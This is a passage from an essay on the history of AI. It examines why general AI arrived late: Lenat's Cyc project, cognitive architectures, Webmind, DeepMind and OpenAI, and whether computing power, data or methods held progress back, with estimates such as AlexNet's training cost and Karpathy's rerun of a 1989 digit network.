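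The researchers who left may not have been the few who could have brought about general AI. Most came from the best-known AI departments, and the revival of neural networks took place largely elsewhere. Haigh traces it to groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano, often led by people trained in engineering or psychology. Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s but moved to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. If Guha had stayed at Cyc, he would have kept adding to a store of hand-written knowledge, which is not how general AI eventually came about.

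The crash of 2001 offers a rough test of whether a shortage of researchers was the main obstacle to general AI. Industry's share of new doctorates fell from 49% to 29% in two years, and most of the difference went to universities. If the shortage had been the main obstacle, general AI should have progressed faster a few years later, but there was little sign of that before 2012. By 2006–07 industry was hiring 54% again. The test is weak, though, because these were new graduates from every specialty, and some would have needed many years to produce anything important. AI also had no shortage of students by then. CRA's *Taulbee In-Depth* (2012) lists it among the specialties with the most doctoral graduates over the four years it covers.

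A stronger test would compare departments near Silicon Valley that lost many students to Internet companies in the late 1990s with departments of similar quality that lost few. If the first group contributed less to machine learning over the following decade, after adjusting for earlier contributions, that would be evidence of harm.

The Internet also did a good deal to advance AI research. The companies that had hired AI researchers for search and shopping had the money and the computers to use neural networks as soon as they worked. One of Hinton's students took the new speech-recognition method to Google, which quickly put it on Android phones. Web pages later supplied most of the text from which language models learned. Mauldin and Norvig quite possibly did more for general AI by helping to build the Web than they could have done by staying in the laboratory.

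Industry now hires a larger share of new computing PhDs than it did at the height of the Internet boom, and AI has never advanced faster. In 2025 the share was 61.4% in a group of American departments that CRA has followed since 2020. The comparison is a little unfair to Hurst, because a graduate who goes into industry today may work on general AI, which almost no company would have paid for in 1997.

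## Projects that aimed at general intelligence

Cyc, the project Ramanathan Guha left to work on the Web, was a serious attempt to build general AI. It ran for almost forty years under Douglas Lenat, and no other attempt before 2010 came close to it in staff or funding.

### Why Lenat chose to write common sense by hand

Lenat made his name with two programs designed to make discoveries. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb about what is interesting in mathematics. It varied and combined the concepts until it reached the natural numbers and the primes, which Lenat recognised and named. After that, its output became trivial. According to Liu's *Cyc*, a long, mostly hostile history that draws on archives, Lenat concluded that AM could make only about as many discoveries as it had rules of thumb.

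His next program, Eurisko, could invent new rules of thumb. In 1981 and 1982 it designed winning fleets for a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. Lenat removed its bad ideas every morning and gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win. Eurisko also eventually stopped producing new ideas.

Lenat thought people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge. A doctor who is stuck on an infection, for example, may think of it as an invading army and try to contain it. Lenat believed a program would need a similar stock but couldn't collect one by itself, because learning happens only at the edge of what the learner already knows, and reading takes common sense. He thought people would have to "prime the pump" by typing the first million or so facts into Cyc, after which it could read and learn the rest.

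Lenat started the project in 1984 at MCC, the research consortium in Austin. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles within roughly a decade, along with the common sense its writers took for granted. Most articles were one paragraph long, so at a paragraph per person per day the work would take about 150 person-years. Each article needed dozens of new common-sense concepts at first, but the researchers expected this to fall to one new concept for every ten articles. They wrote that if they couldn't represent one example of each of the 400 or so kinds of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

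The Cyc team soon found out how much an ordinary sentence leaves unsaid. "Grebes have small wings" could mean that the wings are short in centimetres, short for a water bird, small next to the rest of the grebe, or any of three other things, and Cyc needed a separate relation for each. To follow "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive, that people react only to events they have heard about, and that news of the famous reaches their old enemies. The team gradually stopped encoding encyclopedia facts and concentrated on the background knowledge that encyclopedias leave out.

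### How Cyc could work out a sentence

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave several pairs of sentences that grammar and word statistics could not settle. One pair is "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", where a pen may be something to write with or an enclosure for animals. Suppose the program has these three assertions:

1. If one thing is inside another, it is smaller than the other. In logic, (∀x)(∀y)(inside(x, y) ⇒ smaller(x, y)).
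2. Writing pens are smaller than boxes.
3. Boxes are smaller than animal pens.

For "The box is in the pen", the program tries both meanings of "pen". If the pen is for writing, assertion 1 implies that the box is smaller than the pen and assertion 2 implies the reverse, so the program rejects that meaning. If the pen is for animals, assertions 1 and 3 agree. For "The pen is in the box", the animal pen produces the contradiction, so the program keeps the writing pen. Nobody had to write a rule for either sentence, and assertion 1 also applies to suitcases and garages.

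Assertions like these are usually true but have exceptions, such as a matchbox that is smaller than a fountain pen. Cyc therefore treated nearly every assertion as true by default, and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion instead of looking for a proof. It also grouped assertions by context, because some hold only in certain situations. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, but a surgeon can see a patient's heart during heart surgery.

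One well-chosen assertion could save Cyc's staff from typing in many others. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), Lenat's last defence of the project, gives the example of knowing that a moose is not a mouse. There are on the order of a hundred million such facts about the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff pointed Cyc to the biologists' classification and added a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

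Speed was a much harder problem. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle derive whatever followed from the assertions, but it was far too slow, so the team wrote special modules for common types of question. One stored in advance which things lie inside which others, so it could tell in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 such modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. Switching it off had no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

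I find this footnote more damaging than most criticism of Cyc. The only fully general part of Cyc's reasoning never helped. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff asked human experts how they did the job quickly, and often wrote another module based on the answer. Expert-system companies had worked in much the same way.

### Forty years of typing

Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, published little, so Liu collected figures from talks, interviews and news reports. The table combines these with figures from Lenat's own papers.

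| Date | Assertions | Cost so far | What Lenat expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Few | One year's work | A desk encyclopedia in about ten years |
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 person-years | Reading and learning within ten years |
| 2001–02 | 1.5 million | $60 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all human knowledge by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | Not known | The pump was 95% primed |
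| 2022–23 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years and $200 million | A partnership with language models |

The figure for 1995 is low partly because the team had to enter Cyc's knowledge again after moving to a much more expressive logic around 1990. Cyc's original language stored facts as lists of properties, which could not express a sentence such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize".

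Cyc had less trouble with money than most AI projects. MCC's member companies paid for the first ten years, so Lenat had neither academic deadlines nor customers. Cycorp then relied on contracts, about half of them from government, and by Liu's account it stayed profitable and free of debt. But Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps only half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

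Lenat's own forecast provided the clearest test of his theory. In 1991 he expected Cyc to hold about ten million facts by 1994 or 1995, and from then on to learn more easily by reading than from its staff. Cyc passed ten million between 2001 and 2015, but it did not start learning by reading. In a 2006 trial, a system that translated English into Cyc's language got about half of the sentences right. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking every assertion by hand before it was added to Cyc.

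### What Cyc could do

In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers thought it was ready for commercial use. Cyc had already had customers for years. Liu found detailed descriptions of only two applications. One was a database for American intelligence analysts, with entries on more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. The other helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find heart patients for their studies. A researcher typed a request in restricted English, and Cyc offered possible readings of each part. The researcher picked the right ones, and Cyc turned them into a database query.

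Lenat said that the clinic's system needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a percent of the total, and that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's general knowledge could be reused, unlike that of an ordinary expert system. These figures are the best evidence in Cyc's favour, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked them. Liu thinks Cyc's known commercial applications did the same things as products from Oracle or IBM. In anonymous online posts, some former employees suspected that a simpler program written for each customer would have done most of what Cyc did for them. Lenat himself called Cycorp "the last surviving large expert system company" when speaking to other veterans of the business in 2018.

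All this is hard to settle because Cycorp never published a systematic evaluation or a score on a public benchmark, and around 2015 it took most of its technical documentation off the Web. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's being closed may be why it had so little influence on AI research.

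Secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Cycorp gave away part of the system, as OpenCyc, from 2001 to 2017, and Liu found no significant application of it.

### Lenat's defence

Lenat and Marcus argued that language models were too unreliable to trust where mistakes have serious consequences. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. Cyc could show every step behind an answer and where each fact had come from. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two kinds of system so that each could check the other.

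The point about checking is a good one, because Cyc's staff can find and correct the assertion behind a false conclusion, and nobody can do that with a language model. But the proposal also undercut Lenat's decades-old argument that no machine could understand language without a hand-built store of common sense. By 2023, as Liu points out, Lenat was hoping that language models would translate English for Cyc, because they were often better at it. Those models had no such store, and current ones have no trouble with the pen and the box, so they must have picked up the necessary knowledge, or something that works as well, from text.

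Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and notes that many who know about Cyc dismiss it as a failure. Cyc did fail to achieve Lenat's own aim. Liu's claims about its value to customers are less well supported, because Cycorp did not answer Liu's questions and the companies that kept paying it have said very little.

### Soar and the cognitive architectures

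Other researchers thought AI mainly lacked a good general mechanism for thinking. A cognitive architecture is a set of such mechanisms, typically for memory, attention, learning and choosing actions, that is supposed to stay the same for every task. The best known is Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s.

Suppose Soar is controlling a robot that is looking for the kitchen from a corridor with two doors. One rule proposes the left door, another proposes the right, and no rule prefers either. This is an impasse. Soar then sets up the smaller problem of choosing a door and works on it with whatever knowledge it has, for example by simulating each choice. If the simulation shows that the right door leads to the kitchen, the robot takes it. Soar also stores a new rule that prefers the right door in this situation, so the same impasse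 won't happen again.

Soar learns by saving the results of its reasoning as new rules, and this works the same way for any subject. But each new rule only saves the result of reasoning Soar could already do. If Soar simulates moving through a building, for example, the simulation is useless unless someone has given it a correct map. In 1997 Soar programs flew simulated American aircraft in a large military exercise, after people had written thousands of rules for the task.

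*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) covers more than eighty architectures and over 900 practical projects that used them. This is about eleven projects per architecture in forty years, and many were research demonstrations. The number is probably low because users, like the shell vendors' customers, had to write the rules themselves and could usually do the job with something simpler. Having so many architectures also split the effort, since knowledge written for one would not normally run on another.

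Lenat thought that copying the details of human psychology, such as the limits of short-term memory, was a distraction for anyone who wanted to build a thinking machine.

### Webmind and the AGI community

The Internet boom funded one company that aimed at general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who later popularised the name AGI, co-founded Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind, in New York in 1997. In his design, many software agents, each specialised in language, statistics or reasoning, worked on one shared network of concepts. He expected general intelligence to emerge from their interaction. To earn money, the company worked on sorting documents and predicting financial markets from the news.

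Webmind grew to more than a hundred people, many of whom worked on its products. It ran out of money in 2001, after the crash, before all the parts of its system had worked together. Four years was much too short to test an idea like Goertzel's, though he had no strong evidence that it would have worked with more time.

Goertzel and some of his colleagues started again with a much smaller company, Novamente, and later released part of their software as the open-source project OpenCog. Peter Voss had his own firm. A workshop near Washington in 2006 brought together people working on such projects, and an annual AGI conference began in Memphis in 2008. Their groups had a handful of staff each, and none produced a system close to general intelligence.

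These projects did, however, keep general intelligence respectable enough as a goal for a few young researchers to hold it openly. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, went on to write a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in Switzerland. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's founders said they wanted to "solve intelligence", a goal as ambitious as any in the Dartmouth proposal. They started with video games. In 2015 the company described a program that learned to play 49 old Atari games. Its only inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score, and it began by pressing buttons at random. DeepMind used the same learning method, network design and settings for every game, and on more than half of them the program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score.

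It was still narrow in one sense, because each game needed a newly trained network that couldn't play the others. But nobody had programmed in any knowledge of the individual games, whereas a comparable expert system would have needed 49 sets of rules.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders worried, among other things, that Google would control the technology. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and its 2018 charter named AGI as the aim. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but by OpenAI's later account donors gave it only about $130 million. It spent its first years on games and robots, and released its first GPT language model in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, five times what Cyc had cost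 in total.

The two companies differed from Cyc, Soar and Webmind mainly in where their programs' knowledge came from, and that made them easier to fund. A program that learns can be scored, so investors could watch it improve. Hassabis could show them a program that played an Atari game badly at first and very well after a few hours of training, while Lenat could only report that Cyc had more assertions than the year before and say that it would begin to learn once it had enough.

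### Was general AI ever seriously tried?

Voss and Jovanović complain that hardly anybody works directly on AGI, and a stronger claim is that general AI failed because nobody made a proper attempt. The table compares the projects. The figures for Cyc and the $130 million for OpenAI are published totals. The rest are rough estimates, with person-years based on staff numbers and Webmind's cost assuming the $100,000 per person-year that Liu found at Cycorp.

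| Project | Period | Person-years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984–2023 | 2,000 | $200 million |
| Webmind | 1997–2001 | 200–300 | $20–30 million |
| DeepMind before Google | 2010–2013 | About 100 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| OpenAI before Microsoft | 2015–2018 | About 200 | $130 million |

When a large company decided to back them, OpenAI had used roughly a tenth of the labour that Cyc received in total, and DeepMind about a twentieth. Even if half of Cycorp's work went on customers' problems, about 1,000 person-years remain, more than six times the labour planned in 1985. Lenat also had a secure first decade, a stable team, a single goal and no need to publish, all of which the veterans said they lacked. It's therefore hard to claim that nobody seriously tried to reach general intelligence with hand-written knowledge. Japan's Fifth Generation project was larger still, though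 it aimed at new kinds of computer as much as at general AI.

The claim is much more accurate about learning. Before 2010 no sizable project set out to reach general intelligence with neural networks. The researchers who kept working on neural networks focused mostly on particular tasks, such as reading digits and recognising speech, while most people who talked about general intelligence preferred other methods.

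Lenat thought few people attempted anything on Cyc's scale because smaller projects brought rewards much sooner. He estimated that about six person-months of work on a program without much knowledge is enough for an impressive demonstration and a thesis, and that about ten person-years produce an expert system a company can sell. Further work brings almost no reward until the system has most of common sense, which he thought would take thousands of person-years, so students stop at the demonstration and companies at the product. Cyc had still not reached that reward after 2,000 person-years. DeepMind and OpenAI had results to show every year or two, so they never had to work that long without a reward.

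## Tests of the computing-power, data and method explanations

Lenat could hardly have copied DeepMind or OpenAI, because no computer in 1984 could have trained their programs in a human lifetime. Researchers can test the effect of this sort of obstacle by experiment, unlike that of academic incentives or funding. They can count the operations a program needs, rerun an old program on a new machine, or change only the training data.

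### Thirty years at a million instructions a second

The best-known argument about computing power comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI had "marked time" for thirty years because the power of its computers had stagnated. By his figures, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, doubling about every 22 months, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

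| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | About a million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
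| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Workstation | A few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Workstation | A few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

The prices are approximate. DEC sold the PDP-1 for about $120,000, not millions. But the pattern is believable, and it arose because AI researchers used the savings from cheaper computers to give more people a machine of the same speed.

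Money was tight, but many researchers also thought they already had enough computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, considered existing computers sufficient and joked that the field was waiting for "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec disagreed because he worked on robot vision, and his laboratory's PDP-10 in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. By 2000 his view had become respectable. Janega (2000) reports that Bruce Buchanan, then president of the main American AI society, said the field had learned that it needed much more computing power before it could put most of its theories into practice.

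Moravec's best evidence comes from work that the freeze in computing power did not hold back. Computer makers lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years. Mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s, with about 100 MIPS, they were driving across the country. Even a program that worked purely with symbols could need a lot of computing power. The program that settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996 ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

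Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that computing speed was what mattered. If it was, he asked, why had a few researchers with supercomputers not made much faster progress? He also noted that Moravec's examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those problems needed fast machines. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to need knowledge, and there was no obvious reason why a faster computer would supply it.

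Moravec replied that AI had never been able to afford a supercomputer. Some laboratories did get a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors, but in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer ran at 20. He had no good answer to Hanson's point about knowledge. Hanson was right about programs whose knowledge people typed in, since XCON on a machine a thousand times faster would still have had the same 6,200 rules. Language models have since acquired much general knowledge by processing text, which takes enormous computing power. Knowledge and computing power were therefore less separate than Hanson thought, but that was very hard to see in 1998.

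Moravec also estimated how much computing power a human mind needs. Robot-vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so it does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. His estimate had risen a hundredfold since 1974, and another commentator suggested it was still a hundred times too low.

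Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to do about 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s. That was a good forecast, since a $1,600 graphics card of 2022 does about 8 × 10¹³ simple operations a second. But an IBM supercomputer had passed 10¹⁴ by 2005, and nobody knew how to give it human-level intelligence. If Moravec's estimate of the power needed is about right, computers could have run a human-level program years before anyone knew how to produce one. Producing such a program by training takes far more computation than running it.

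### When could anyone have trained AlexNet?

Geoffrey Hinton and two students won the 2012 image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet. Counting the arithmetic operations it required gives a rough idea of how early anyone could have built it.

1. To guess what is in one picture, the network does about 0.72 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.44 billion operations.
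2. Working out how to adjust the connection strengths afterward takes about twice as much again, so each picture costs about 4.3 billion operations.
3. The training set had 1.2 million pictures, and the network went through it about 90 times, which makes 108 million presentations.
4. The total is 4.3 billion × 108 million, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An estimate based on the hardware is nearly the same. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If the cards ran at a third of that speed on average, they did 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

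At a million operations a second, the job would take about 15,000 years. A machine that ran a million instructions a second would have taken longer, because old machines needed several instructions for each operation. In 1989, Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs spent three days training a network to read handwritten digits on a Sun-4 workstation. The network was the ancestor of the check reader that NCR sold. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the program in 2022 and published its size. Counted in the same way as AlexNet, it needed about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the workstation managed about 250,000 a second, or one for every 40 instructions at its rated speed of 10 MIPS. Training AlexNet would have taken that machine 60,000 years.

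If the speed of a researcher's machine had doubled every year from 1989, as Moravec found it did in the 1990s, training AlexNet would have taken a year on a 2005 machine and a week on one from late 2010. Hinton's students trained it in a little under a week in 2012, so they seem to have done it almost as early as anyone with an ordinary university budget could have.

Somebody with an extraordinary budget could have had enough computing power for the training by 1998. Moravec put the fastest supercomputers of that year at a trillion calculations a second, a speed at which the training would have taken five or six days. In practice the machine would have run well below its top speed, but a few months would have been enough. However, those supercomputers were used to simulate nuclear weapons, and the training pictures did not exist until 2009.

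The freeze probably held back robots and speech recognition by several years, but it can't be the main reason nobody built a general system before 1990, since the rest of the computer industry had nothing fast enough either. If AI laboratories had kept buying million-dollar machines, a laboratory that spent $3 million in 1990 could in principle have had 3,000 MIPS, at $1,000 per MIPS. If those machines needed 40 instructions per operation, as the Bell Labs workstation did, training AlexNet on them would have taken 200 years.

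Better methods would not have closed a gap of this size. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that seven years of improvements had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. With all those improvements, a 1-MIPS machine would still have needed more than 300 years. AlexNet was also a narrow system that only labelled pictures. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a 1-MIPS machine about ten billion years.

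Since 2012 companies have rapidly increased the computing power they use to train AI, whereas AI laboratories did the opposite during the freeze. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models his company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. That upper limit is 200 million times AlexNet's total, and reaching it in fourteen years would mean a doubling every six months. Chips became several hundred times faster over the period, but this accounts for only a small part of the increase. Most of it came from using tens of thousands of chips to train one program for months.

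### Rerunning a 1989 program

Karpathy's reconstruction is also the cleanest available test of method and data. He kept the 1989 network at its original size of 9,760 adjustable numbers and tested how much he could improve it with what researchers had learned in the 33 years since. The original pictures of digits are probably lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection and shrank them to match. He counted errors on about 2,000 digits that were not used in training.

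| Version | Training pictures | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Copy with modern methods | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Copy with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Copy with both | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Modern methods cut the errors by about 60%, and seven times as much data cut them by a third. In one of the most useful changes, Karpathy moved each picture by up to one pixel in a random direction before showing it to the network, so that the network could not just memorise where the ink was. Another, dropout, switches off a random quarter of the units in one layer at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them.

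Computers available in 1989 could have done all of this. Bell Labs could have shifted its pictures by a pixel if somebody had thought of it. This is good evidence that methods held the field back, at least a little.

But the improvements required more computation. The modern methods needed 80 passes through the pictures instead of 23, so training would have taken about twelve days on the old workstation instead of three. To test more data, Karpathy ran 100 passes over 50,000 pictures. That is 30 times as many presentations as in 1989, and would have taken the workstation three months. Such a long run would have been hard to justify for a drop in the error rate from 4.1% to 2.7%, especially as people would also have had to be paid to label the extra 43,000 digits.

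Karpathy then ran out of ideas that helped. Many famous later inventions only become useful in much larger networks, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. The result for digits may not carry over to harder problems, because reading digits was an unusually easy task that a tiny network could nearly master, which left little for a larger one to gain.

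In a broader study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used records of how fast programs had improved to estimate how much of the gain came from faster machines. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, enough for a program to score about 95% against one ten years older. Roughly half of that gain came from hardware, and the share was similar for Go programs and physics simulations. Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware.

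These numbers are very noisy, and Grace warned that they probably overstate programmers' progress, because people publish records of the problems on which they are doing well. For example, some industrial planning software roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, but she heard of it because of that success. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* recounts a presidential science council's claim in 2010 that the gains from algorithms "vastly exceeded" those from processors. Grace's figures don't support a claim that strong.

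All six of her fields are narrow and have clear scores. Progress in them shows that, even in the slow decades, AI and related fields could improve their methods when they had something to measure. But a better chess algorithm brought nobody closer to a program that could read a story. She also found that machine learning was making steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with signs of faster progress only in some recent work on vision.

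### Text instead of linguists

Speech recognition at IBM is the test case for the data explanation. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI programs for language strongly emphasized knowledge. A standard example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To see that "flies" is a verb in one and a noun in the other, a reader has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

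IBM's group, under Fred Jelinek, did not try to write such facts down. Communications of the ACM quotes Jelinek's joke that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. For each possible sentence, the program multiplied the probability that someone saying it would produce the recorded sounds by the probability that anyone would say it at all, then chose the sentence with the highest result. The group estimated both probabilities from examples, and the second, at least, required only text.

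The program needed a great deal of text. By 1984 it had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which form 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion possible sequences of three. If all sequences were equally common, IBM's 100 million words of text would supply four examples of each pair, but only one example for every 1,250 three-word sequences. In real text some pairs are far more common than others, so "of the" appeared constantly and most reasonable pairs never appeared. Ten times as much text would clearly have helped, but there was nowhere to get it.

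Speed was an equally serious limit. The 1984 program was reliable, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence, so it was hard to demonstrate. Jelinek's group then applied the same approach to translation, with great success. Wilks described the method as "big data, small program". IBM did not consider it AI, although DARPA had funded similar research as AI.

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested the effect of data by training the same four learning methods on increasing amounts of text, from a million words to a billion. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and the extra text made much more difference than the choice of method. Most research at the time compared methods on a million words or fewer, so a researcher could easily spend years on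 improvements that more text would have made irrelevant.

The Web ended the shortage of text. At a guess of 300 words a page, the 50 to 120 million pages that O'Leary reported for 1997 held 15 to 36 billion words, more than a hundred times IBM's collection. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, most of them from web pages. There was enough text for a fairly good language model by the late 1990s, but computers were not yet powerful enough, and nobody trained one for some twenty years.

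Pictures are different because the network needed a label for each one. The 1.2 million pictures used to train AlexNet came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009. They found the pictures on the Web and paid tens of thousands of people online to check what was in them. A researcher in 1995 would have lacked the pictures, the cheap labour and the computer. All three were available by late 2010, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest two years later.

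### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years "general methods that leverage computation" had proved the most effective by a large margin. Researchers usually assume that their computers won't get faster, which would mean they could improve a program only by adding more human knowledge to it. This works for a while, but computers do get faster, and the added knowledge makes the program complicated and hard to scale up. Eventually a simpler program that searches or learns on a much larger scale beats it. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who lost were usually those who had thought hardest about the problem. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

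The essay explains much of the slow period. Expert systems were the quickest way to build a useful program on a 1-MIPS machine, but they gained almost nothing as machines improved. The essay is less useful as advice to someone in 1985, because a researcher who followed it then would have had to accept bad results for about 25 years.

Faster machines also don't make every general method work. In 1998 Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish physicist and computer scientist, reminded Moravec that Japan's Fifth Generation project had boasted of how many logical inferences its computers would make each second, and that not much had come of it. Logical deduction is a general method, but the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described uses up the extra speed. Cyc's general theorem prover never became useful, even on computers vastly faster than those of 1984. Sutton's lesson depends on methods that improve in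 proportion to the computing they receive, and for a long time nobody knew which methods those were.

Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the convolutional networks that had succeeded in computer vision contained a large element of human design. Their designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left, so the networks did not have to learn it. Brooks also objected to the amount of data and electricity such programs consume.

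Experiments since then suggest that both men were right, for different amounts of data. Karpathy tried replacing the 1989 convolutional network with a tiny transformer, a newer design that doesn't assume a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, and couldn't match the original's performance. In 2020 a Google team found that large transformers did slightly worse than large convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. Built-in knowledge substitutes for data, so it helps when data are scarce, as they were before 2010, and becomes a handicap when they are plentiful.

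Language models fit Sutton's "bitter lesson" less neatly than they seem to, because they learn from human knowledge, in text that millions of people wrote for other purposes. Sutton has made the same point in interviews, and he doubts that the models are a clean example of what he meant.

### How much of recent progress is method?

Modern models make it possible to put numbers on the question, though not very precise ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

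*C = k × ln F + b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations in its training, *k* is how much ability extra computation buys, and *b* is the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, they needed models that differed only in size, and found them in three generations of Meta's Llama, each of which came in several sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.30 a year.

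Better methods therefore reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of e^(0.30/0.168), or about six, each year. The leading models were improving by 0.55 a year in total, so on these figures a little over half of the improvement came from better methods and the rest from more computation. This split is very close to the one Grace found for chess.

The agreement may be luck, since estimates of how fast costs were falling ranged from no fall to fiftyfold a year. One generation of Llama implied a fourfold fall and another a twentyfold fall. In the equation, the share that better methods contributed could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

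Kaplan, writing from inside an AI company, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in ability in recent years. OpenAI had proposed that the leading companies agree on a common limit to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before it learns to do tasks. Kaplan was arguing that such a limit would miss most of what matters, so he had a reason to choose striking cases. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The ability score comes from an Anthropic version of a public index that combines many benchmarks.

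| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved, scoring 130, 133 and 140, though they were almost equally good at predicting text.

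Reinforcement learning also uses computation, so the table doesn't prove that a new method can replace computation. When OpenAI released o3, it said the model had used about ten times as much computation in training as o1. Some of the gain between the two models came from this extra computation, used in a stage of training that the pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

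### Why method and computing power are hard to separate

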